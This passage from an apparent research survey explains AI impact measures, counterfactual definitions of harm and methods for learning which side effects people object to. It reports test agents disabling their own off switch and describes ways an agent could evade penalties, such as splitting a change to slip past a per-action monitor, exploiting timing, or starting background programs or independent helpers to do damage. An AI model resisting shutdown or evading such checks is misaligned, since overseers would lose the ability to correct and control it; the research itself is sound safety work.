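The early tests used gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of a few squares. In 2019 Turner and colleagues used five, four of them from other researchers' work, and each had one mistake for the agent to avoid. The mistakes were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling the agent's own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. They used 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning a random value to every state. An ordinary learning agent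 pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into the person and disabled the switch. An agent with relative reachability still disabled the switch and also put the vase back. The agent with AUP avoided all five mistakes, although it planned with a perfect simulator of the room. In the crate level, it needed only five random goals to avoid the mistake.

Krakovna's team tested the future-task method in 2020 by counting how often per game the agent took the sushi, broke a vase or pushed a box into a spot where it was permanently stuck.

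| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

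The exact method made no mistakes in the levels it could handle, but a three-box puzzle was too large for it. The neural network could handle that puzzle, though its agent still got about a third of the boxes stuck.

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife, the grid game with the fragile green cells, as a harder test. The agent earns points for building or removing certain other patterns. The damage score compares where the green cells are with where they would have been without the agent. It is the smallest total distance cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other, plus a penalty for cells that appeared or vanished.

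Wainwright and Eckersley first tried penalizing agents for each cell that differed from its starting state. On levels where nothing changed by itself, the penalty made agents safer but less useful. Without it, agents that had to build patterns completed 48% of their task and did 35% of the maximum possible damage. These figures fell to 42% and 21% with a penalty weight of 1, and to 27% and 13% with a weight of 2.

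Some levels also contained yellow cells that kept sprouting at random. In these levels, the starting-state baseline caused the same problem as in the sushi restaurant, and agents destroyed the new growth to restore the original board. When the task was to remove patterns, a weight of 0.5 raised disturbance to the yellow cells from 9% of the maximum to 91%. When the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 cut the share of successful runs from 64% to 7% without reducing the damage.

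In 2020 Turner and colleagues tried AUP in SafeLife with just one auxiliary goal, a nearly meaningless one. They used 100,000 random moves to train a neural network to compress the board into a single number, and the goal was to make that number large. The agent spent the next million steps learning how large it could make the number from different positions, and then learned the real task with the AUP penalty in place.

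| Task | Damage, compared with the same agent without a penalty | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | More |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Fewer |
| Build patterns, random growth | 39% | 11% more |

Surprisingly, even such an arbitrary goal protected the green cells. The researchers suggest that wrecking a structure makes many goals harder for an agent to pursue, so measuring its ability to pursue almost any goal will reveal the loss. But they could not explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one. In the levels without random growth, a simple penalty on changed cells sometimes protected the green cells better, though it reduced scores more. With random growth, agents under that penalty usually scored no points. Turner's team tested the agents in the main comparison on their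 training levels, so those figures don't show how well the protection carries over to new levels.

### Can a useful measure ignore what people value?

Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction releases ten tonnes of oxygen and another, equally productive, releases one tonne of poison. The system chooses the poisonous reaction over the harmless one however heavily the penalty is weighted. Raising the weight enough to stop the poison shuts the plant down, because the harmless reaction incurs an even larger penalty.

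Mass is a crude measure of harm. A measure based on options might do better, since poison removes more options than oxygen does, but it would work only if the agent's auxiliary goals involved something that the poison kills. It could also discourage the agent from doing good, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if the agent found a free way to do it.

Krakovna accepts that a useful measure needs some information about human values, but she doesn't think this makes the measure pointless. On AXRP, she suggested two ways to include that information. An agent could describe the world in terms that people care about, such as whether a vase is whole, rather than the position of every molecule. Designers could also give more weight to the auxiliary goals that matter most. She added that a separate term for impact might be easier for people to inspect than one learned reward covering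 everything.

This is a reasonable defence of a more modest claim. Impact measures can give some protection by default to things nobody mentioned, though designers still have to say what matters. How much protection those things get depends on whether losing them affects the agent's other goals.

### Whose possibilities?

All three methods measure what the agent could do, but other people can lose something without the agent losing any ability. For example, after the script merged file 2 into file 1 and emptied file 2, the agent could refill file 2 from the merged file with a command or two. In the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, its ability to pursue any goal differs between them by at most a fraction 1 − γᵏ of the largest possible value. With γ at 0.996 and two steps, that is 0.8%. The agent therefore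 receives almost no penalty for emptying the file and has no reason to refill it, so the file is still empty when the nightly program opens it.

On the AXRP podcast, Filan asked Turner why we should measure what a robot can no longer do after it breaks your vase, when the problem seems to be what you can no longer do. Turner said that convenience is a large part of the reason, because a designer knows exactly which actions a robot can take, but nobody knows how to write down everything a person can do. He added that as long as the robot can still do what people want and people can still correct it, there is a limit to how much they can lose. That seems right when the robot breaks a vase it could replace, but not when it injures a person.

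### Ways round the penalty

An agent can't reduce its total penalty under AUP by splitting one large change into many small ones, if nothing else in the world is changing. Cutting an ability from 0.8 to 0.1 in seven equal steps adds a penalty of 0.1 each time, for the same total of 0.7 as a single cut. But splitting the change would get past a monitor that flagged only single actions with a penalty above, say, 0.2.

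Timing is a more serious loophole. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that has two steps in which to disable its off switch before someone shuts it down. Its only auxiliary goal earns 1 for every step it stays on. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Waiting one step is valued at 249, on the assumption that the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for acting now is only 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent stays on or is shut down. In their tests, an agent that compared single steps this way disabled the switch unless the penalty weight λ was greater than 1, and at such weights the agents never completed the other levels' tasks.

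Rollouts fixed this by comparing disabling the switch with doing nothing until the shutdown. But they also introduce errors. Lindner and colleagues point out that a robot that simulates jumping and then doing nothing can't account for how it plans to land.

An agent could also get something else to do the damage. Suppose it starts a background program that deletes old photos every night. Once the program is running, the deletions happen even if the agent does nothing that day, so a stepwise baseline doesn't penalize the agent for them. The agent is penalized only for starting the program, and that penalty covers only the effects that the rollout reaches. If the rollout covers an hour, the agent isn't penalized for the first night's deletions. Inaction from the start is a better baseline here, because there would be no program without the agent. Even so, the agent is penalized only if losing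 the photos affects one of its auxiliary goals.

Penalizing gains in ability offers partial protection. An agent that creates an obedient helper becomes more capable, so it incurs a penalty. A helper that acts on its own may not make the agent more capable, so creating one may incur no penalty.

### Chaotic and hidden worlds

In a chaotic world, even ordinary actions eventually change almost everything. If a robot walks across a field, next year's weather will differ from what it would have been. Lindner and colleagues argue that penalizing all such changes gives every action a large penalty, so the robot stands still. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight until the robot moves, the penalty may be too small to prevent real damage. Better prediction makes this problem worse, because an agent that foresees more of its effects is penalized for more of them.

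One remedy is to describe the world more coarsely, for example by tracking total sales instead of every customer. But a storm is large enough to appear in a coarse description, and a capable system may learn a finer one. Lindner and colleagues prefer Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities. As far as anyone can tell, walking across a field doesn't make a hurricane more likely to hit a city, while deliberately steering one there does. They knew of no impact penalty that worked this way. SafeLife's damage score does something similar by comparing average positions over 1,000 further steps, but it was meant only for testing agents.

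Agents that work on computers and in offices also can't see much of what they affect. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents, because they require observable states and nobody can fully observe an open-ended environment. For example, an agent can't calculate how its script would affect a program that runs every night if it doesn't know the program exists.

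In 2019 Turner's team suggested that a few relevant goals might be enough when an agent sees only part of its world. A developer could first train a robot to handle vases, clean floors and operate machines, then use those skills as its auxiliary goals. In an office, the goals might be that the nightly program finishes and that colleagues can log in. Someone still has to write this list, but it would be shorter than a list of forbidden acts because each goal covers many acts that would cause the same failure.

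### Who sets the weight?

The usual advice is to start with a high weight, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can skip the safe range. In the file example, a designer who lowers λ from 0.5 to 0.25 skips past the point where the agent starts deleting the file.

Turner has also come to doubt that impact measures could prevent the worst outcomes from very powerful AI, even if they worked. He told AXRP that competing companies would each have a reason to allow their systems a little more impact, and that some would probably allow too much. Krakovna worried that a seemingly effective measure might give developers a false sense of security and lead them to drop other safeguards.

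### Work since 2025

Researchers have continued to adapt these methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses a stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects, so it doesn't discourage improvements. The earlier off-switch tests suggest that such a penalty might not stop an agent from resisting shutdown. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP and adjusts λ while the agent runs.

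Other recent papers focus more on those who might be harmed. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective based on people's power to achieve their goals rather than the agent's power. The AI system needs some understanding of how the world works and a model of how people behave given their goals. This measure would count the empty file 2 as a loss if the system knew that somebody relied on it. A single total for power could still miss losses. Krakovna's team noted in 2018 and 2020 that if an agent swaps one option for another, a measure of its overall control may not change, even though the first option is gone.

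*HarvestBench* (2026) tests language-model agents on harm to animals. The task instructions never mention the harm, and an agent has to use extra fuel to avoid killing an animal. The benchmark measures what an agent will give up to prevent harm, which can differ from how it answers questions about animals. An impact measure might assign no penalty to the same death if the death left the agent's own options unchanged.

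*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP and the future-task method protect "the agent's own options". It proposes first limiting harm to the recipients of an action, then letting the system pursue an objective only within that limit. The system then has to work out who the recipients are and what would count as making them worse off.

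## Can harm be defined by what would otherwise have happened?

A standard philosophical test for harm is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. The comparison is with how she would have fared in the same circumstances without the act, not with how she was before. If a patient gets sicker after an operation but would have got even sicker without it, the operation did not harm her.

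Impact measures also compare the world with a baseline such as inaction, but they measure what the agent can still do. The counterfactual account measures how well off a person is, so it can register a loss that leaves the agent's options unchanged. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turned the account into a formula that an algorithm can use when choosing between actions.

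### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Suppose half the patients with a disease survive without treatment. Treatment A saves another 10% of patients and kills nobody. Treatment B saves another 30%, but kills 20% who would have recovered on their own.

| Of every 100 patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Survive, and would have survived untreated | 50 | 30 |
| Survive only because of the treatment | 10 | 30 |
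| Die only because of the treatment | 0 | 20 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 40 | 20 |
| Total survivors | 60 | 60 |

Richens and colleagues point out that doctors favour a treatment that never kills anyone over one that sometimes does, even when both have the same overall survival rate. An algorithm that maximises survival has no reason to choose between the two.

Their formula captures the difference. The harm done by action a, once we know that it led to outcome y, is:

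h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y* is an outcome that a chosen default action might have produced instead, and the sum runs over all such outcomes. P(y* | a, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y* in this same case, given what actually happened. U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The "max" counts a case as zero if the default would have been no better, so a benefit to one patient can't cancel a harm to another.

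Let the default be no treatment, and let survival be worth 1 and death 0. Under treatment B, 40 of every 100 patients die, and 20 of those 40 would have lived without treatment. If a patient dies after treatment B, the harm is 0.5. Before treatment, the expected harm is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Treatment A's expected harm is 0, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway.

Expected benefit, which counts gains over the default rather than losses, is 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in average utility over the default, which here is 0.1 for both treatments. An agent that maximises average utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for the same amount of extra benefit.

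To make an agent averse to harm, they subtract the expected harm a second time, multiplied by a weight λ:

V(a) = E[U | a] − λ × E[h | a]

With λ = 1, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Giving no treatment scores 0.5, so the agent would withhold B even if it were the only drug available. In general, the agent accepts extra harm only if the extra benefit is at least 1 + λ times as large. When λ = 1, a drug must save two lives for every life it takes, and B saves only 1.5.

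Someone who counts only lives will object that withholding B leads to ten more deaths in every hundred. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but it lets whoever sets λ specify how much worse it is to kill than to let die. With any λ below 0.5, the agent would use B if nothing better were available.

### What a drug trial leaves out

In a large trial of these treatments, 50% of untreated patients would survive, compared with 60% of patients on either drug. The trial would not show that B kills people who would have lived, because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. The results for B would also fit a drug that kills nobody, or one that, out of every 100 patients, saves all 50 who would have died and kills 40 of the 50 who would have lived. The expected harm could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.4.

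Knowing how the treatments work can narrow this down. In Richens and colleagues' version, both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, but the dangerous one kills everyone who is allergic to it, which is 20% of patients. Half of all patients would have recovered untreated, and the allergy is unrelated to natural recovery, so half of those the drug kills, or 10% of all patients, would otherwise have lived. An equation for each patient's response that includes allergy as a variable contains this information, but a table of survival rates doesn't.

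An agent without such equations can assume the worst harm that is consistent with the data. It will then never accept more harm than λ permits, but it can be far too cautious. In the example above, both treatments would get an assumed harm of 0.4 and a score of 0.2, so the agent would refuse even treatment A, which harms nobody.

### A lower dose of an antipsychotic

Richens and colleagues tried their objective on aripiprazole, a drug for psychotic symptoms. They used a published model, fitted to randomised trial data, that predicts how much a given daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. The default was a dose of zero.

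The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With a harm weight of 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Close to the maximum, small gains in average effect came with large increases in harm, so a dose with a 2% smaller effect reduced expected harm by 90%.

That is 90% of a very small amount of harm. With the paper's parameters, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10 points on the symptom scale, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. This is why even a weight of 100 moved the dose by only 2 mg. The harm figure is also calculated from the model, not measured in patients. It depends on the assumption that whatever makes a patient respond unusually at one dose has a matching effect at every other dose, which the trial averages can't confirm. The experiment shows that the calculation is feasible and can change a decision with little loss of benefit, but it is weaker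 evidence about how much harm doctors could avoid.

### Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk

Designers who want a careful agent often penalise it for variable outcomes. Richens and colleagues use an example to show how this can go wrong. Alice has invested $80 in the stock market, and her return averages $100 but varies widely. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything from 0 to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned.

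An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the stake by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. An assistant that subtracts a penalty for variance never makes the clever trade, whatever the size of the penalty. The trade doesn't change the market's ups and downs, but the penalty counts them as if the assistant had caused them. With a large enough penalty, this assistant cancels the investment, even though that costs Alice $20 on average.

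A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone. The clever trade has no expected harm, because Alice ends up with $10 more than she would have had, whatever the market does. The assistant makes that trade if its harm weight is above about 12. Below that, it too multiplies the stake by 20, so an assistant with the right formula for harm can still be reckless if it gives harm too little weight.

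### Agents that only score outcomes

Survival, profit and risk-adjusted return are all *factual* objectives, meaning that one can calculate the score from the circumstances, the action and the outcome. A reward learned from people's ratings is also factual if it depends only on those three things. Richens and colleagues prove that for every factual objective, some change in the environment will lead the agent to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it is retrained after the change. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would have been at least as good for the person on average and done less harm. The theorem requires only a default action, two other actions, and a person who cares about both the outcome and which action the agent takes.

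The proof uses pairs of worlds with identical outcome statistics. In one world, treatment A is safe and treatment B kills 20% of patients who would have lived. In the other, their effects are reversed. Both treatments have a 60% survival rate in both worlds, so a factual objective gives each treatment the same score in either world. An agent that prefers the same treatment in both worlds therefore does needless harm in one of them.

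In the dose model, which is more realistic, patients' responses vary more at higher doses, so an agent that penalises variance chooses a lower dose, which is also less harmful. But if untreated patients start to vary a great deal and the drug reduces that variation, the same agent chooses a dose that helps less on average and harms more.

The theorem establishes that a bad change exists, but not that it is likely to happen. Counterfactual reasoning also doesn't solve the problem by itself. A harm-averse agent does the right thing in both worlds only if it has correct information about which one it is in, and no amount of outcome data can provide that. Richens and colleagues prove that their objective never leads to needless harm in any environment, but their proof assumes that the agent has the correct causal model.

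### When something else would have done the same damage

Suppose an agent empties file 2 at 9 p.m., an hour before a scheduled clean-up would have emptied it. At midnight a program opens the file and fails. The program would have failed even if the agent had left the file alone, so the basic formula assigns zero harm to the agent's action. Most people would still say that the agent broke the program. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same result. In their standard example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack surely harmed him, even though he would have been no better off without it.

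Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, answer with a more careful definition of cause, called *actual causation*. An action is an actual cause of an outcome if changing the action would have changed the outcome while some other facts stayed as they actually were. For the file, let A be 1 if the agent empties it, C be 1 if the clean-up removes its contents, and F be 1 if the program fails. The equations are:

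C = 1 − A

F = 1 if A = 1 or C = 1, and otherwise 0

The actual values are A = 1, F = 1 and C = 0, because the clean-up found nothing to remove. If we change A to 0 and recalculate everything, C becomes 1 and the program still fails. But the program works if we hold C at its actual value of 0 when we change A. The agent's action was therefore an actual cause of the failure.

Richens and colleagues get the same result by another method. They calculate harm along selected causal paths, and here they leave out the effect of the agent's action on the clean-up. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has said how to select the paths, so the modeller can choose whichever ones give the desired answer.

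Some freedom is justified, though. In one case that Richens and colleagues discuss, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a more skilled thief from taking $2. In another, a bystander who can't rescue Bob shoots him painlessly before a torturer can kill him slowly. The two cases have the same causal equations, but people tend to think that the thief harmed Bob and the bystander didn't. A definition based only on causal structure would therefore get one of them wrong.

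Too many people can also count as causes under actual causation. Suppose an officer does not try to save a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. Yet if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction counts as a cause of the death. Richens and colleagues think this verdict is wrong, and they seem right.

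Which method to use probably depends on what the answer is for. The basic formula is a sensible guide when an agent is deciding whether to empty the file, because sparing the file for an hour would help nobody. Actual causation is more useful when people want to know afterwards which program to fix. The basic formula can also be dangerous, because two agents could each use it to justify destroying something that the other was about to destroy. This problem is worse when damage has many contributors.

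### Failing to help

A simple counterfactual account, on which an act harms someone if they would otherwise have been better off, counts too much as harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman harmed him. By the same reasoning, every decision not to give a gift would be a harm.

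Richens and colleagues deal with this by comparing an action with a default action. If Batman's default is to keep his clubs, keeping them leaves Robin as well off as the default would, so the harm is zero. If Robin had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would be a harm.

Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility* instead, a level of well-being d below which a person counts as badly off. In their definition an action harms someone if both of these are true:

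1. The outcome leaves the person below d.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The word "caused" here means actual causation. Robin's default is presumably to have no new clubs, so he doesn't fall below it. If he has been Batman's caddy for years and has received a set every season, his default is higher, and Batman harms him by stopping. The paper makes the same point with a waiter who gets no tip. He is harmed in the United States, where he depends on tips, but probably not in a European country where nobody expects one. The actions, the causal structure and the sums of money can be the same in both countries.

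The default utility therefore assumes that somebody can determine from law, custom or past promises what a person may reasonably expect. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for this and regard that as a strength, because people can use the definition to see what they disagree about. Suppose an AI system that reads brain scans is more accurate than doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumour. The family may take as the default what a human doctor would have achieved, while the hospital may take what the best available policy achieves. Making that disagreement explicit is helpful in a courtroom, but an agent that has to act in the next second needs a number for the default, and to set it the agent would need facts such as which country the waiter works in.

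A fixed threshold can also miss harm to people who end up above it. Richens and colleagues describe a theft from Bob, who has $1. A colleague of Bob's takes pity on him and replaces what he lost. If the threshold is $1, Bob does not end up below it, so the theft counts as harmless. The theft would count as a harm only if the threshold were higher than anything Bob had reason to expect.

### Choosing the comparison

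Measuring harm against a default action can also fail. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient who then has a rare and terrible reaction. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so the formula compares that action with itself and gives a harm of zero, even though the drug injured the patient.

Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct. Someone asking whether the drug hurt the patient should compare it with no drug, while someone asking whether the doctor was negligent should compare the treatment with the guidelines. Both questions are reasonable, and their answers can differ.

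If the default is what a competent agent normally does, and agents normally empty the source file, then emptying it would count as harmless. This matters for software agents because that default is tempting.

The list of available actions can matter as much as the default. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car on a highway detects a stationary car eight seconds ahead. Its rules give the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, which is too long, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him slightly. A collision would have injured him badly. Under their definition, the car harmed Bob but did not *strictly* harm him, because the collision would have been worse. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If we add that option to the model and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The same objection applies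 to the script that emptied file 2, since it could have checked for duplicate lines instead.

With three or more options, comparing them in pairs can go round in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct an example with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A, and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. It is easy to see how this can happen if harm means the share of patients who do worse than they would have on the other drug. Take three drugs, P, Q and R, and three equally common types of patient:

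| Type of patient | Best drug | Second best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | R |
| 2 | Q | R | P |
| 3 | R | P | Q |

Two thirds of patients do worse on drug Q than on drug P, two thirds do worse on drug R than on Q, and two thirds do worse on P than on R. Whichever drug a doctor chooses, there is another that most of her patients would have done better on.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition based on expected utility, which always gives a consistent ranking. But if only survival counts, expected utility can't distinguish the safe treatment from the one that kills a fifth of its patients. Another way to avoid circular rankings is to compare every option with a single default, such as no treatment. Each option then has one number for its harm, so the options can be ranked consistently, though the ranking may change with a different default.

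### What an observer can infer from behaviour

People who oversee an agent may want to know how much harm it expects to do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer could learn about this without looking inside the agent. They assume the agent chooses its actions using an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the overall results of each action in the environment where people have watched it. They also assume the observer knows those results.

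Suppose every outcome is either good or bad for the person affected. Let S₀ be the share of good outcomes under the default and S₁ the share under the agent's action. The harm that the agent expects must then satisfy:

max(0, S₀ − S₁) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(S₀, 1 − S₁)

The limits given here follow from the paper's definition of harm. The printed theorem has different limits, which would wrongly rule out treatment A's harm of zero.

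For both treatments, S₀ is 0.5 and S₁ is 0.6, so the expected harm lies between 0 and 0.4. An agent that prescribes treatment B might believe that it harms nobody, or that out of every five patients it kills two who would otherwise have lived. Its prescriptions and their results would be the same under either belief.

The limits are more informative when outcomes are lopsided. If an action turns out well in 99% of cases, it can be expected to harm at most 1% of people. If the default turns out well in 90% of cases and the action in 30%, the action can be expected to harm at least 60% of people. An observer can detect harm that is large enough to lower the average, and can rule out widespread harm when almost everyone does well, but can't detect harm that is offset by equal benefits to other people.

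Even these limits require results for the default action, and an agent that never takes that action won't produce them. The limits also apply only where the agent's beliefs are accurate, and they widen if its beliefs are only roughly right. Bellot and colleagues see their findings as a reason to study how to design agents' world models and infer what they contain. Questioning a copy of the agent gives evidence that its behaviour can't, provided the copy answers truthfully.

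### Outside medicine

These definitions suit medicine unusually well because trials measure what happens with and without a drug, "no treatment" is an obvious default, and survival is a fair measure of how well off a patient is. An agent editing files has no comparable trial data, no obvious default, and no fair measure of how well off the people affected are.

In the earlier forecast, emptying file 2 has a 10% chance of breaking a report with a weight of 50, so the expected harm is 5. Suppose the default is to merge the files and leave file 2 alone. If the report would have failed anyway in a fifth of the cases where it breaks, because another of its inputs is missing, the counterfactual harm is 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 = 4. To calculate this, the agent would have to know the default, how the report depends on its inputs, and how much anyone minds if it fails.

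The default is the easiest of the three to supply. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing an agent's side effects by comparing each action with a default: the alternative that serves the same intention while committing the agent to as little as possible in the outside world. If the agent wants to send an email, the default might be to save a draft. A contract fixes the default in advance, so an operator can't look at the price and then choose the comparison that makes the agent's action look cheapest. This would also prevent harmful habits from becoming the standard of comparison.

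A causal model is harder to obtain, but software offers a substitute. An agent that tests its script on a copy of the machine can also take the default action on a second copy and compare the two, whereas a doctor cannot both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from the same patient. Richens and colleagues note that counterfactuals can be measured directly in a simulation because all the hidden factors are known. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed system for investigating accidents among AI agents, uses a similar method after an accident. It records a run's random seeds, model versions and tool responses, then replays the run with one action removed to see whether the harm still occurs. If an exact replay is impossible, it runs many replays and reports a range. Neither copies nor recordings show how people would have reacted, and replay has the same weakness as the basic formula, because removing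 one action changes little if another agent would have done the same damage.

When people are part of the system, researchers have to make assumptions about them. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies tools that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers and require her to choose from it. Such tools can make experts more accurate on average, but they do harm when an expert who would have been right on her own gets the answer wrong because of the tool.

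Researchers can't tell from the data alone how often a shortlist misleads an expert who would have been right without it. But they can if they assume that removing wrong answers from a list that contains the right one never turns a correct choice into a mistake. The tool then does harm exactly when the expert is right on her own and the shortlist omits the right answer, and researchers can count these cases before anyone uses the tool. No experiment can verify the assumption for individual decisions. Experiments can test a weaker version about average success rates, but it gives only a range for the harm. Using choices people had made in two earlier studies, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so a designer who wants the most accurate tool may have to accept that it will mislead some experts.

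For agents that take many actions in a row, Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected harm from the reward at every step, so that an agent's Q-values include the harm it expects to do later. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines, for each step, the share of people who do worse under the chosen action than under an alternative that is worse on average, and how much they lose. Both can be large, as with treatment B, which raises survival from 50% to 60% while killing 20% of patients. But each step needs its own default and counterfactual, so errors in the causal model have more chances to affect the result.

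The remaining term is U, the number for how good an outcome is. The formula in *Counterfactual harm* uses the preferences of a single "user", but whose preferences an agent should use is a separate question. For the team meeting that an agent cancelled in ClashBench, a calculation based on the user's preferences would show no harm. To detect any, the agent would need to know what the meeting was worth to the team, which nobody had written down.

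## Can a system learn which side effects people object to?

The team whose meeting an agent cancelled could have said how much the meeting mattered to them, but nobody asked. Several research groups have tried to learn from people how bad a side effect is, instead of using a formula. Their systems ask people questions, study what people have left alone, collect complaints, or estimate how well others will be able to carry on afterwards.

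### Asking before making a doubtful change

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the world as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The agent knows that it may change some features and must not change others. It doesn't know whether the user would object to changes in the rest, so it treats them as forbidden too. It then looks for the best plan within these limits, and asks the user only about uncertain features whose change might allow a better plan.

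In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a switch. It could dirty a carpet on the way, or open a door and either move a box or walk round the boxes. The robot has no reason to ask about a third box or an outside door, because its best plan would not involve them whatever answers it got.

If the robot can ask only one question, it picks the one with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose it already knows a permitted route that takes 60 seconds. Crossing the carpet would take 10 seconds, and going through the door and round the boxes would take 30. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is forbidden and the door is allowed. It then takes 60 seconds when asking about the door would have got it there in 30, a regret of 30 seconds. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is forbidden and the carpet is allowed, which gives a regret of 60 − 10 = 50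 seconds. The robot therefore asks about the carpet.

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), a later paper by the same researchers, covers cases where an agent has no plan known to be safe. The agent asks as few questions as it can to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

This design is cautious even about things the user never thought to mention. But someone still has to supply the list of features, and only the user's answers count, so the person who wanted a meeting room might well have told the agent to cancel the other team's booking.

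### Inferring preferences from how people left a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method based on the observation that people who live in a room have already arranged it to suit themselves. For example, if a vase is still whole in the middle of a busy floor, they have probably been walking round it.

The robot assumes that a person, Alice, acted in the room for some time before it arrived, and that she usually chose actions that served her preferences. Her preferences are a set of weights θ, one for each feature of the room. The robot looks for the weights that make the room's present state s₀ most likely:

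p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

The sum covers every history that could have ended in s₀. The robot then adds Alice's weights to a multiple of the weights for its own task and plans with the total.

Suppose there are five equally short ways across the room and four of them go through the vase. If Alice didn't care about the vase, it would have a one in five chance of surviving one crossing. If she did care, it would almost certainly survive. A robot that first thought the two equally likely, and then found the vase intact after one crossing, should be about 83% sure that she cares. But if the vase stands in a corner that Alice never passes, it survives either way, and the robot learns nothing about whether she cares.

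Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated rooms against two impact penalties, one on any changed feature and one based on relative reachability. All three spared a vase in the middle of the room. In a room with a moving toy train, the penalty on changed features made the robot break the train immediately to keep it where it was. In another room, the train needed a new battery, but the robot's task reward didn't cover this. Only the robot that had inferred Alice's preferences delivered one, because both penalties counted using up a battery as damage. That robot had also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, since one was missing.

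The method failed to protect the vase in the corner. The robot gave the vase almost no weight and broke it on the way to its goal. Both penalties prevented this. When the researchers didn't tell the robot where Alice had started, it considered routes she could have taken past the vase and left the vase alone.

These robots also had a complete model of the room and a ready-made list of features, including the number of broken vases. Shah and colleagues point out a more fundamental limitation. People need oxygen in the air, but it is there regardless of what they do, so the method would not infer that they want it there.

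*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) shows that a few observed choices often fit more than one set of preferences, because people have false beliefs and biases. For example, people may leave a file undeleted because they value it or because they have forgotten it.

### A learned penalty that ranks below the task

The robot that dirtied a rug by pushing a box over it had no information that the rug mattered. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes how such a robot can learn this after deployment. It first collects feedback about side effects, for example when a person approves or corrects its actions. It can also explore by itself, which may mean dirtying the rug to learn the penalty. It then learns to predict the penalty in situations it hasn't met, and plans again.

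The penalty always ranks below the task. The robot minimises the expected penalty among the policies π that satisfy:

V(π) ≥ V* − δ

V(π) is the expected task reward under π, V* is the highest achievable task reward, and the slack δ is how much of that reward the user will give up to avoid side effects. Suppose the robot loses one point per second, the straight route takes 20 seconds and the route round the rug takes 26. Going round loses 6 more points, so the robot does it with a slack of 10 but pushes the box over the rug with a slack of 5.

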